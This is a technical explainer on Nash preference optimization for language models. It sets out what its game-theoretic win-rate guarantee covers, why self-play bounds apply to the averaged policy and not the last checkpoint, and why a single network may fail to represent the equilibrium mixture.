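# Which policy the guarantees of Nash preference optimization cover

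## The preference game and what its equilibrium guarantees

Nash preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between pairs of responses. A developer starts from a model that already follows instructions, asks a judge (people or another model) which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjusts the model towards what the judge prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such comparisons, first fits a reward model that scores each response individually, then trains the language model to score highly. Nash preference optimization replaces the reward model with a game in which two models answer the same prompt and the judge picks the winner. It trains towards the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

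Nash preference optimization is attractive because a model that plays the equilibrium is guaranteed to win at least half the time against any rival. Strictly, this guarantee covers the exact equilibrium, which training only approximates. Many convergence proofs concern an average over all the rounds of training, and others concern a game with altered payoffs, but a user gets a single answer from one saved version of the model. How much of the guarantee applies to that version depends on its exact terms, which are more specific than this summary suggests.

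### The game and its value

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. A policy π gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so a language model with fixed decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word) is a policy. A preference model P takes a prompt and two responses and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. They require only that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) sum to one, so a response compared with itself wins half the time.

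The preference game does not require a score for each response. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a number and makes the preference between two responses depend on the difference between their numbers. Under that model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. A preference model can represent preferences that don't follow this rule.

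The win rate of π against π′ averages the preference over prompts x from a distribution ρ and over one response from each policy:

The probability that policy π is preferred to policy π′ is P(π ≻ π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ], where x is drawn from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y′ from π′(· | x).

The training objective is then

π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ).

The equilibrium policy π* is the one that does best when each policy is matched against its own strongest rival, meaning the rival it does worst against.

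The equilibrium policy's worst-case win rate is exactly one half because the game is symmetric. If player one commits to a policy first, player two can copy it and tie, so no policy has a worst case better than one half. If player two commits first, player one can copy that policy and secure at least one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a finite game of this kind, the order of commitment does not affect the value, provided the players may randomize. The value is therefore exactly one half, and a policy that attains the best worst case wins at least half the time against every rival.

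### Three responses in a circle

A prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

This is a preference cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A model that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. C loses to B at the same rate, and B to A. If the players could not randomize, whoever had to choose a response first would win only 30% of the time against a player who chose second.

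No rival beats a policy that gives each response with probability one third. Against a rival that always gives A, this policy scores (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, and it scores the same against a rival that always gives B or always gives C. Its score against a rival that mixes the three is a weighted average of these equal scores, so it scores exactly 0.5 against any rival.

For a general policy with probabilities (a, b, c), the rival A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.3c. Since a + b + c = 1, this equals 0.5 + 0.2(b − c). The same calculation gives 0.5 + 0.2(c − a) for rival B and 0.5 + 0.2(a − b) for rival C. The best rival therefore beats one half by

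0.2 × max(b − c, c − a, a − b).

The three differences sum to zero, so the largest of them is zero only when a = b = c. The uniform mixture is the only equilibrium of this game.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the responses consistently. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, gives an example in which three people rank three responses from best to worst as 3, 1, 2, as 2, 3, 1 and as 1, 2, 3. When their votes are averaged, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. If everyone ranks consistently, a cycle with equal probabilities can't exceed 2/3, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The figure of 0.7, chosen for easy arithmetic, therefore requires some judges whose own preferences are cyclic. For example, nine in ten judges could come from a group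 like the one above, while one in ten prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

A reward model handles such a population poorly. Munos and colleagues construct one from three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. If type 1 makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, a Bradley–Terry reward scores y₁ slightly higher than the other two answers, so a policy that maximizes it always answers y₁. The equilibrium policy answers y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30%. If type 1 grows to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximizing policy switches to always answering y₂, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change.

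When one response beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. If A instead beat C with probability 0.6 in the example, the equilibrium would be to always answer A.

### Measuring how far a policy falls short

The exploitability of a policy, worked out above for (a, b, c), is the best rival's win rate against it minus one half. It is never negative, because a copy of the policy scores one half, and it is zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium. To compute it, we only need to check rivals that always give the same response to a given prompt, because a mixed rival's win rate is an average of theirs.

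Theorems often bound a related number, the duality gap. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define it as the highest payoff any policy gets against π minus the lowest payoff π gets against any policy. If the exploitability is e, these payoffs are 1/2 + e and 1/2 − e respectively, so the gap is 2e. A bound of 0.1 on the gap therefore allows a rival policy to beat π up to 55% of the time. The bound also depends on the payoff scale. Some authors count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and on that scale a payoff shortfall of ε is a win-rate shortfall of ε/2.

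The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures something else, how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ μ) = sum over y of π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) ).

The divergence of π from μ is zero when the two agree and grows as π puts weight where μ has little. With many prompts, we average it over them. It is not symmetric. A policy that always answers A has divergence log 3, about 1.10, from the uniform policy, but the uniform policy has infinite divergence from that policy, which gives B and C no probability.

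| Policy (a, b, c) | Best rival | Rival's win rate | Exploitability | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | any | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | C | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0, 0) | C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

Developers use KL divergence as a penalty to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model they started from. Subtracting this penalty from each player's payoff creates a different game with a different equilibrium. Theorists use KL divergence to measure how close a trained policy is to its target. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy's exploitability is at most the square root of half its divergence from the equilibrium, so a small divergence implies small exploitability. The bound can be loose; for the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is 0.19, but the actual exploitability is 0.04.

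### What the guarantee averages over, and against whom

The guarantee is that the equilibrium policy has an average win rate of at least one half against every rival in a stated class, as measured by the preference model in use. The average is over prompts from a given distribution, the responses sampled from both policies, and the judge's randomness. Each part of this guarantee can fail to match what a user cares about.

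In the ideal game, the guarantee holds on every prompt that has positive probability, not only on average. Suppose the equilibrium policy lost on balance to some response on one such prompt. A rival could give that response there and copy the equilibrium policy everywhere else. It would tie on all other prompts and win on this one, so its average win rate would exceed one half, which the guarantee forbids. Cai and Zheng (2026) state the guarantee in this per-prompt form in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*. But the argument requires that both the rival and the equilibrium policy can change their answer to one prompt without changing their answers to the others. A neural network may not be able to do this, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. Within a class of networks of one size, a policy could win 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half against the same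 rival, and still satisfy the averaged guarantee.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes the practical procedure as a search in which both players choose from the same parameterized family of policies, so the class of rivals is limited to that family. It excludes a larger model that can write responses to which every policy in the family assigns negligible probability. An exact equilibrium within the family may also not exist, because the minimax theorem requires a class that is closed under mixing, and networks of a fixed size do not generally form one.

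A preference of 0.7 from the judge may mean that seven people in ten firmly prefer A, or that everyone leans towards A but wavers. The game treats these cases alike. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that a response which part of the population strongly likes and another part strongly dislikes looks the same, in expectation, as one that nearly everyone accepts. Similarly, a policy that wins on average but occasionally produces something catastrophic looks the same as one that never does. They propose that the players optimize a measure of risk instead of the average. The objection seems right, and it applies to the exact equilibrium as much as to any approximation of it.

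The guarantee also averages over the policy's draws, so it doesn't hold for every single answer. Against a rival that always says A, the uniform policy in the example wins 50% of the time on average, but it ties when it draws A, wins 70% of the time when it draws C and wins only 30% of the time when it draws B.

Developers fit the preference model to a finite set of comparisons and solve the game using the fitted model. If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than δ, the equilibrium policy still wins at least 1/2 − δ of the time against any rival policy under the true preferences. But δ must bound the error on every pair of responses, including pairs far from the data, so good average accuracy is not enough. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this problem by letting the adversary choose a plausible preference model as well as a rival policy.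 The adversary's problem is then no longer convex, and the usual convergence arguments for a game with a fixed preference model do not apply directly.

Finally, guaranteeing a win rate of at least one half against every opponent is a different aim from maximizing the win rate against a particular one. If the opponent is known to answer A, the best reply is C, which wins 70% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins only half the time. But C loses to B 70% of the time. A published win rate against one fixed baseline is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable a policy is, and training against one fixed opponent does not protect the policy against a better opponent.

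Average utility gives a separate reason to accept the floor. Suppose each person assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with less noise the larger the parameter η. Comparisons do not fully reveal the utilities, so any method may miss the response with the highest average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that bounds the loss. For large η, the best achievable average utility is at most about η/2 times the equilibrium policy's, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a better factor. For a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward, the worst-case factor is at least about η. The equilibrium is therefore a defensible choice even for someone who cares about utility and not about winning, though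 its worst-case loss still grows with η.

### One policy that randomizes

An equilibrium policy may have to mix over responses, but a single language model can do this. In the example, the equilibrium policy is a model that gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner that picks actions after seeing some context, such as a search query, and learns only which of two actions won. Its solution is a probability distribution over policies rather than a single policy. The learner draws a policy from the distribution, and that policy picks the action. For example, if one model always answers A, another B and a third C, drawing one of them with equal probability for each prompt gives the same win rates as the single uniform model. But each of the three has an exploitability of 0.2 by itself, so someone who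 keeps only one of them loses the mixture's guarantee.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) give a formula for converting a random draw among policies into a single policy with the same win rates. The single policy's probability of each response is the average of the original policies' probabilities, weighted by the chance of drawing each policy. They assume the policy class is convex, meaning that it contains all such weighted averages. The formula averages probabilities of whole responses, but it does not provide a way to find one set of network parameters that produces them.

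### Where the idea comes from

The equilibrium policy is known in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, as a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras considered it in 1965 as a way to choose among alternatives when majority preferences form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn worked it out in detail in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, list economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who later rediscovered it independently. They also proved that, among randomized voting rules meeting a few basic conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy two consistency requirements. First, if the rule chooses the same lottery for two separate electorates, it must also choose that lottery for the combined electorate. Second, variants of an alternative must together receive the probability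 that the alternative would have had alone, divided in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only choices.

The requirement about variants suits language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. If we add an exact copy of A to the example, the two copies share A's probability of one third, and B and C keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are less straightforward. If the judge slightly prefers a paraphrase of A to A and otherwise treats them alike, the paraphrase gets the whole third and A gets zero, although the win rates hardly change.

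Dudík and colleagues introduced the concept to machine learning as the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models in December 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. At about the same time, Swamy and colleagues, who call it the minimax winner, built a general method for learning from preferences on it. They tested the method on continuous control tasks, such as steering a simulated body, but not on language models. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty, all these names refer to the same thing.

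### Four policies to keep apart

The equilibrium policy is π*, the policy that has the one-half guarantee. Training produces a sequence of policies, one per round. The averaged policy picks one of those rounds at random and draws the whole response from that round's policy. The last iterate is the policy after the final round. The deployed policy is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) that a developer selects, together with the decoding settings used to answer users.

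The averaged policy can have zero exploitability even when the last iterate is as exploitable as any policy in the game. If three rounds of training yield a model that always answers A, then one that always answers B, then one that always answers C, the averaged policy is the uniform mixture of the three, which has zero exploitability. The last iterate always answers C and loses 70% of its matches against a model that always answers B.

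## Self-play: a guarantee for the average of the rounds, not for the last one

Real algorithms change a policy more gradually than a run in which the model always answers A, then always B, then always C. But gradual training does not extend the guarantee from the averaged policy to the last iterate, because the standard convergence proof bounds the exploitability of the average and does not assume that the policy in any individual round is hard to exploit.

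### The multiplicative-weights update

In self-play, a model trains against its own current version. Fix one prompt, let π_t be the policy in round t, and let g_t(y) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to a response drawn from π_t. The multiplicative-weights update, also known as Hedge, sets

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η g_t(y)) / Z_t.

Here η is the step size, and Z_t is the sum of π_t(y) exp(η g_t(y)) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Responses that do well against the current policy gain probability from those that do badly. At η = 1, the probability of a response that wins 60% of the time grows by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, relative to that of a response that wins half the time. A response with probability zero stays at zero.

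The theory behind this rule is no-regret learning. Suppose a learner plays T rounds against opponents that may change each time. Its regret, Reg(T), is the total score that the best single response would have earned against the same opponents, minus the learner's own total. An algorithm is "no-regret" if Reg(T)/T tends to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. The benchmark is one fixed response for the whole run, which is much easier to match than the best reply to each round's opponent.

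### Why the average inherits the guarantee

Let π̄ be the averaged policy. A rival that always gives response y beats π̄ at a rate of (g_1(y) + … + g_T(y))/T, the average of its win rates against the T policies. The learner's own score is one half in every round, because it plays a copy of itself. Putting both facts into the definition of regret gives

Reg(T)/T = max over y of (win rate of y against π̄) − 1/2.

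The right-hand side is the exploitability of π̄, because there is always a best rival that gives a single response. The averaged policy's exploitability therefore equals the average regret, so any upper bound on the average regret also bounds the exploitability. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for a wider class of games with many players.

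It remains to bound the regret of multiplicative weights. Take the logarithm of the update and add up all T rounds:

log π_{T+1}(y) − log π_1(y) = η × (g_1(y) + … + g_T(y)) − (log Z_1 + … + log Z_T).

The left side is at most log(1/π_1(y)), because no probability exceeds one. On the right, Z_t is the average of exp(η g_t(y)) when y comes from π_t. The win rates g_t(y) lie between 0 and 1 and average to one half, so by Hoeffding's lemma log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging gives, for every response y,

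(win rate of y against π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is the price of large steps, and it doesn't shrink unless η does. If the starting policy is uniform over N responses, the numerator is log N, the best step size is √(8 log N / T), and the exploitability of π̄ is at most

√( log N / (2T) ).

Cai and colleagues define a stricter kind of regret, dynamic regret, as the learner's shortfall against the best reply in each separate round. In self-play, dynamic regret divided by T is the average exploitability of the T policies, while ordinary regret divided by T is the exploitability of their average. The latter can be far smaller because one policy's weakness may cancel another's. No algorithm can guarantee small average dynamic regret against every sequence of opponents, so a general no-regret guarantee cannot cover the individual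 rounds.

### The theorems behind SPO, SPPO and DNO

Swamy and colleagues call their method SPO, for self-play preference optimization. By their Theorem 2.3, when a no-regret algorithm plays against its own current policy, the average of the T policies has a duality gap of at most 2 Reg(T)/T. They count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which makes regret twice as large and the gap four times the exploitability, so the theorem agrees with the identity above.

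SPO's main contribution is removing the second player. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. If both players start from the same policy and follow the same update rule, the symmetry of the game gives them identical losses, and so identical updates, in every round. One model can therefore play both sides. The theoretical version of SPO returns the policy averaged over the rounds.

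Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply multiplicative weights to language models in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO). Each round, they fit a new model so that the logarithm of its probability ratio to the old one matches the logarithm of the exact update. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the network can represent each exact update and that training finds it. Under these assumptions, if η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the averaged policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof adapts a 1999 theorem by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire on repeated games.

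Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) aims at the same update with a different loss, which compares pairs of responses. Rosset and colleagues define a theoretical algorithm that returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. They take its convergence guarantee from Swamy and colleagues and add a theorem that, within a single round, the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training pairs. The constant depends on how well those pairs cover the responses on which the two policies differ. Rosset and colleagues expect these errors simply to add to the error in the averaged guarantee, but they do not prove it. They also state that DNO converges only on average and that deploying the mixture is unrealistic.

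Newer variants have the same kind of guarantee. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the judge's preferences according to how similar two responses are in meaning, and its 1/√T rate holds for the averaged policy in the adjusted game. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lets the preference model change during training and proves a 1/√T rate for the average policy, provided the preference model settles down fast enough. This qualifier can easily be lost in citation. For example, the background section of *RSPO* (2025) describes SPPO as converging to the equilibrium, without the words "on average".

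### How many rounds the bound needs

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible 100-token responses, so log N is 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082. After three rounds, the number Wu and colleagues ran, the bound is √(1,082/6), or about 13.4. Exploitability cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing. It drops below 0.5 only after about 2,160 rounds. It takes 1,082/(2 × 0.05²), or about 216,000 rounds, to guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.05, which means no rival wins more than 55% of the time.

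The guarantee requires even more rounds if the algorithm updates the policy separately after each partial response, as SPO does in theory. Swamy and colleagues bound the gap for this version by 8H√(log |A| / T), where H is the number of tokens in a response and |A| is the size of the vocabulary. For the same responses, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 then takes about 173 million rounds.

These figures assume a uniform start, which for a language model means random strings of tokens. Starting from a good base model changes the numerator of the bound from log N to log(1/π_1(y)), which is larger when the base model is less likely to produce the rival's response y. For a rival that randomizes, the numerator in the proof by Wu and colleagues is the KL divergence of the rival from the starting model. This divergence can be small. A rival that samples 16 responses from the base model and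 submits the best one gives no response more than 16 times the probability that the base model does, so its divergence is at most log 16, about 2.8. Holding that rival to 55% takes about 555 rounds.

Three rounds are still too few. With exact updates, they guarantee only that a rival picking the best of four samples wins at most 98% of the time.

Some rivals become harder to guard against, because any base model gives at least one response a probability of 1/N or less. For a rival that gives this response, the numerator is at least 1,082 and may be much more. Wu and colleagues cover the worst case with the largest value of log(1/π_1(y)) over all responses, which they call a "(large) constant". The 1/√T rate leaves out that constant. A good starting model therefore gives a faster guarantee against rivals that write similar text, but a slower one against rivals that write what the base model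 almost never would. These rivals may include a stronger model with better answers.

The bound also depends on the step size η. For a target of 0.05, the best η is 0.2 in both the uniform and best-of-16 cases. Wu and colleagues used an η of about 1,000 in their experiments, which makes the η/8 term alone about 125, so the bound is vacuous for those runs.

This upper bound holds for every possible game, and a particular game may need far fewer rounds. But with fewer rounds than the bound requires, low exploitability has to be shown by measurement. The averaged policy also takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 216,000 checkpoints would fill about three petabytes. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites the storage and computation needed for many past models as a reason to look for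 methods whose final policy converges. Another option is to merge the checkpoints into one model.

### What the last iterate does

The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy, KL(π* ‖ π_t), shows whether an update moves the policy closer. Substituting the update into the definition gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

Suppose the equilibrium π* gives every response positive probability, as the uniform mixture does in the cycle of A, B and C. No response beats π* more than half the time, and π* ties with itself, so each response it uses must tie with it. Because π* uses every response, it ties with every policy, and P(π* ≻ π_t) is one half.

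By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_t is at least η times the average win rate, which is η/2. The divergence therefore never decreases. It stays the same only if all responses have the same win rate against π_t, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. From any other starting point, every exact update moves the policy away from the equilibrium, however small the step.

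In the earlier example, A wins 52% of the time against the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B 44% and C 54%. At η = 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.52, e^0.44 and e^0.54 and divides by their sum, which gives a new policy of about (0.510, 0.282, 0.208). Its exploitability is 0.2 × (0.510 − 0.282), or about 0.045, up from 0.040, and the divergence rises from 0.0702 to 0.0710. C, the best reply, gained the most in relative terms, as it should. But A, which was already too common, also gained because it beats B.

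Larger steps make the longer pattern visible. The table follows exact updates at η = 5 from the same starting point.

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | KL(π* ‖ π_t) | Exploitability of this round's policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.07 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 6 | (0.18, 0.16, 0.66) | 0.23 | 0.097 | 0.046 |
| 11 | (0.10, 0.80, 0.09) | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.026 |
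| 16 | (0.88, 0.08, 0.03) | 0.91 | 0.160 | 0.018 |

The policy favours A, then C, then B, then A again, becoming more lopsided with each switch. After 16 rounds, some rival beats the last iterate 66% of the time, but none beats the averaged policy more than 52% of the time. The average does this well even though the general bound guarantees nothing here, because η/8 alone exceeds 0.5.

The 16 policies have an average exploitability of 0.095, about five times that of their mixture. If a developer draws one round at random and deploys only that checkpoint, a rival that doesn't know which round was drawn faces the mixture and wins at most 52% of the time on average over the draw. A rival that can observe the deployed model and adapt to it wins 59.5% of the time on average.

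In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that two players who use multiplicative weights move away from an equilibrium that uses every action. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reviews proofs that, with a fixed step size, play drifts towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability, and fluctuates there. In the game of A, B and C, any policy that leaves out one response has an exploitability of at least 0.067, so in the long run every round's policy is more exploitable than the one the example started with.

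Experiments on small games are consistent with this. In a rock, paper, scissors test in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), plain self-play circles the uniform mixture without settling. Wang and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning methods end far from equilibrium even in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. They say that SPO-style training of language models circles in the same way, but they support this only with the theory and these small games.

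### When the last iterate does converge

An equilibrium that uses every response is a special case, and for a language model an implausible one, since most strings of tokens are nonsense. When the equilibrium leaves responses out, it can beat the current policy, and the change in divergence has two parts:

(log Z_t − η/2) − η × (P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2).

The first part moves the policy away from the equilibrium policy and is at most η²/8. The second moves it closer, in proportion to the equilibrium policy's lead over the current one. The policy therefore moves closer whenever that lead exceeds η/8. Early in training, when the model still gives many poor answers, the lead is large and the updates help. If the poor answers disappear and the preferences among the remaining good ones form a cycle, the lead vanishes and the first part outweighs the second.

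With a strict Condorcet winner, the policy eventually stops cycling. Suppose A beats every other response with a probability of at least 1/2 + Δ, and the current policy gives A probability 1 − ε. The inward pull is at least ηΔε. The outward push is at most η²ε/2, because it depends on how much the win rates vary, and they vary little when almost every match is against A. If the step size η is below 2Δ, the pull is stronger, so each exact update raises the probability of A, which tends to one. If A beat C with probability 0.6 in the example, Δ would be 0.1, and the last iterate would converge to the equilibrium for any step size below 0.2.

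Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate when there is a clear winner, with a gap of roughly |Π|/(ΔT), where |Π| is the number of options and Δ is measured on their scale of −1 to +1. Their proof bounds the probability that each round's policy gives to the losing options, so it covers the last iterate too. But it requires more than a Condorcet winner, because no preference between two losing options may be stronger than the winner's smallest margin. The modified example doesn't meet this condition, because A beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C 70% of the time. The rate is also useless for 50,000^100 responses, because the bound grows in proportion to |Π|.

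### Beating the previous round

Rosset and colleagues offer a different reason to trust the later rounds. The exact update is the policy π that maximizes

P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

Keeping π_t unchanged scores exactly one half, because a policy ties with itself and its divergence from itself is zero. The maximizer must score at least as much, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

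Each exact update therefore produces a policy that beats the previous one, by a margin that a developer can estimate from the two models. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. They argue that this property and being able to choose the best round on validation data together remove the practical worry that convergence is guaranteed only for the average of the rounds.

The inequality is correct, but it compares only neighbouring rounds. In the step at η = 1 above, the new policy beats the old one 50.16% of the time but is more exploitable. Beating the previous policy in every round doesn't guarantee progress over many rounds either. In the cycle of A, B and C, a model can switch from always answering A to always answering C, then to B and then back to A. It beats its predecessor 70% of the time at every step and ends where it started. In the run in the table, every round's policy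 also beats the one before, yet the policy of round 16 loses 58% of the time to that of round 6.

If the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model and the updates are exact, each round beats all earlier rounds, and exploitability falls throughout, whatever the step size. This is because a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against any policy, so every update shifts probability from lower scores to higher ones, and these shifts accumulate. But a reward model can also represent such a judge, so the case for training on a game is weakest in the setting where round-by-round improvement means the most.

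The inequality also requires the exact update, which training on finite data only approximates. In practice, scores can fall from one round to the next. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks INPO, another method that trains towards an equilibrium in rounds, on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which measures win rates against a fixed opponent. Its mean win rate over three training runs fell from 52.37% after the second round to 50.83% after the third. This drop doesn't contradict the inequality, since the opponent was not the previous round's policy, and it isn't evidence of cycling, because noise or overtraining could produce the same result.

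### Two tests with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on two problems where preferences form a cycle. In the first, the policy chooses among three options, and the judge averages the preferences of three groups of people. Each group has a single firm preference, as in the population that Munos and colleagues constructed. The equilibrium gives each option a probability equal to the share of people who are indifferent to it. Because this equilibrium is known, error can be measured directly.

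They trained a small network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million steps, and rewarded each choice by its win rate against the policy's 1,000 most recent choices. SPO recovered the equilibrium almost exactly for a range of group sizes. A baseline that kept refitting a reward model to new comparisons usually ended up always choosing one option. Updating the reward model less often made the baseline settle early on an arbitrary option, and updating it more often made training unstable.

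The figure reported for SPO is the average choice over all of training. The result therefore confirms the theorem about the averaged policy but does not show what the network did at the final step. The network could have been near the equilibrium or circling it, and the average would look the same.

The circling is visible in the second test. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", walks on a plane, and the judge compares where two runs end. A run loses to one that ends in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ends farther from the centre wins, up to a radius of 10. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the equilibrium, but by symmetry its end points should be spread evenly over all angles, well away from the centre.

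During training, the ant's end point moved repeatedly around a circle of radius 10. Swamy and colleagues plotted the position every 100,000 steps; they show four training runs and report the same trend in all ten. The points from a whole run cover the circle, which matches the expected equilibrium on average. At any one moment, however, the ant favoured a particular direction, even though the training objective included a fixed bonus for randomness to let the policy mix directions. If a developer stopped training and kept the last checkpoint, the ant would head one way, and a rival could beat it by ending a little farther round the circle.

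## Turning many checkpoints into one model

Self-play's guarantee covers the averaged policy, but developers want to ship one model. Swamy and colleagues give an averaging formula that seems to solve this, since it turns a random draw among policies into a single policy with the same win rates. They conclude that nobody needs to maintain a distribution over policies in practice.

But the developer's model must be able to represent that single policy. Swamy and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the policy class is convex, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size.

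### Why one network may not be able to represent the mixture

In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved that the functions that networks with one fixed layout can compute do not form a convex set for any commonly used activation function (the nonlinear function inside each unit). For several of these activation functions, including ReLU, the set is still not convex after adding every function within distance r of it, however large r is.

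These theorems cover plain feedforward networks with one numerical output, not transformers that output probabilities, but the intuition is similar. The obvious way to average two networks is to run them side by side and average their outputs, which takes a network twice as wide. Averaging a network with a constant function needs no extra width because it only rescales and shifts the output, so *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the set as star-shaped around the constants. This exception doesn't cover averaging two different trained models.

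A toy model shows the problem for probabilities. It has one parameter θ, which sets a score for each of the responses A, B and C from the earlier example:

score(A) = −20θ − 10, score(B) = 0, score(C) = 20θ − 10.

As in a language model, each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

| θ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 0 | −30 | almost always A |
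| 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 | almost always B |
| 1 | −30 | 0 | 10 | almost always C |

Training can therefore produce a model that always answers A, then one that always answers B, then one that always answers C. But no value of θ gives the uniform mixture, because A and B have equal scores only at θ = −0.5, and B and C only at θ = 0.5. At best, the model answers A two thirds of the time and B one third, or B two thirds and C one third. Its exploitability is then about 0.067, so its guaranteed win rate is only about 43%.

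If only the three deterministic policies are available, the best guarantee drops to 30%, and no equilibrium exists.

Convexity restores the guarantee only against rivals in the same class, so a convex class can still be too small. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and a judge who follows a Bradley–Terry model. The judge prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability 9/10, y₃ to y₁ with probability 2/3, and y₂ to y₃ with probability 9/11. Without restrictions, the equilibrium is to always answer y₂. If the model must give y₁ exactly twice the probability of y₂, the class is convex and so has an equilibrium, which is to always answer y₃. Maximizing reward within this class gives a different policy, which answers y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third. The equilibrium policy beats it, but only 50.5% of the time. A rival outside the class that always answers y₂ beats the equilibrium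 policy 82% of the time.

### Keeping the checkpoints

A developer who can't find a single network that matches the mixture can keep the checkpoints and combine them when a prompt arrives, or try to approximate the mixture with one model. The options differ in the resources they need and in whether they preserve the averaged policy's win rates.

| Method | Models in storage | Models run per token | Win rates preserved? |
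|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one checkpoint per prompt | all | one | yes |
| Mix token probabilities with updated weights | all | all | yes |
| Mix token probabilities with fixed weights | all | all | not in general |
| Take a geometric mixture | all | all | not in general |
| Average the parameters | one | one | not in general |
| Distil samples into one model | one | one | up to the new model's error |

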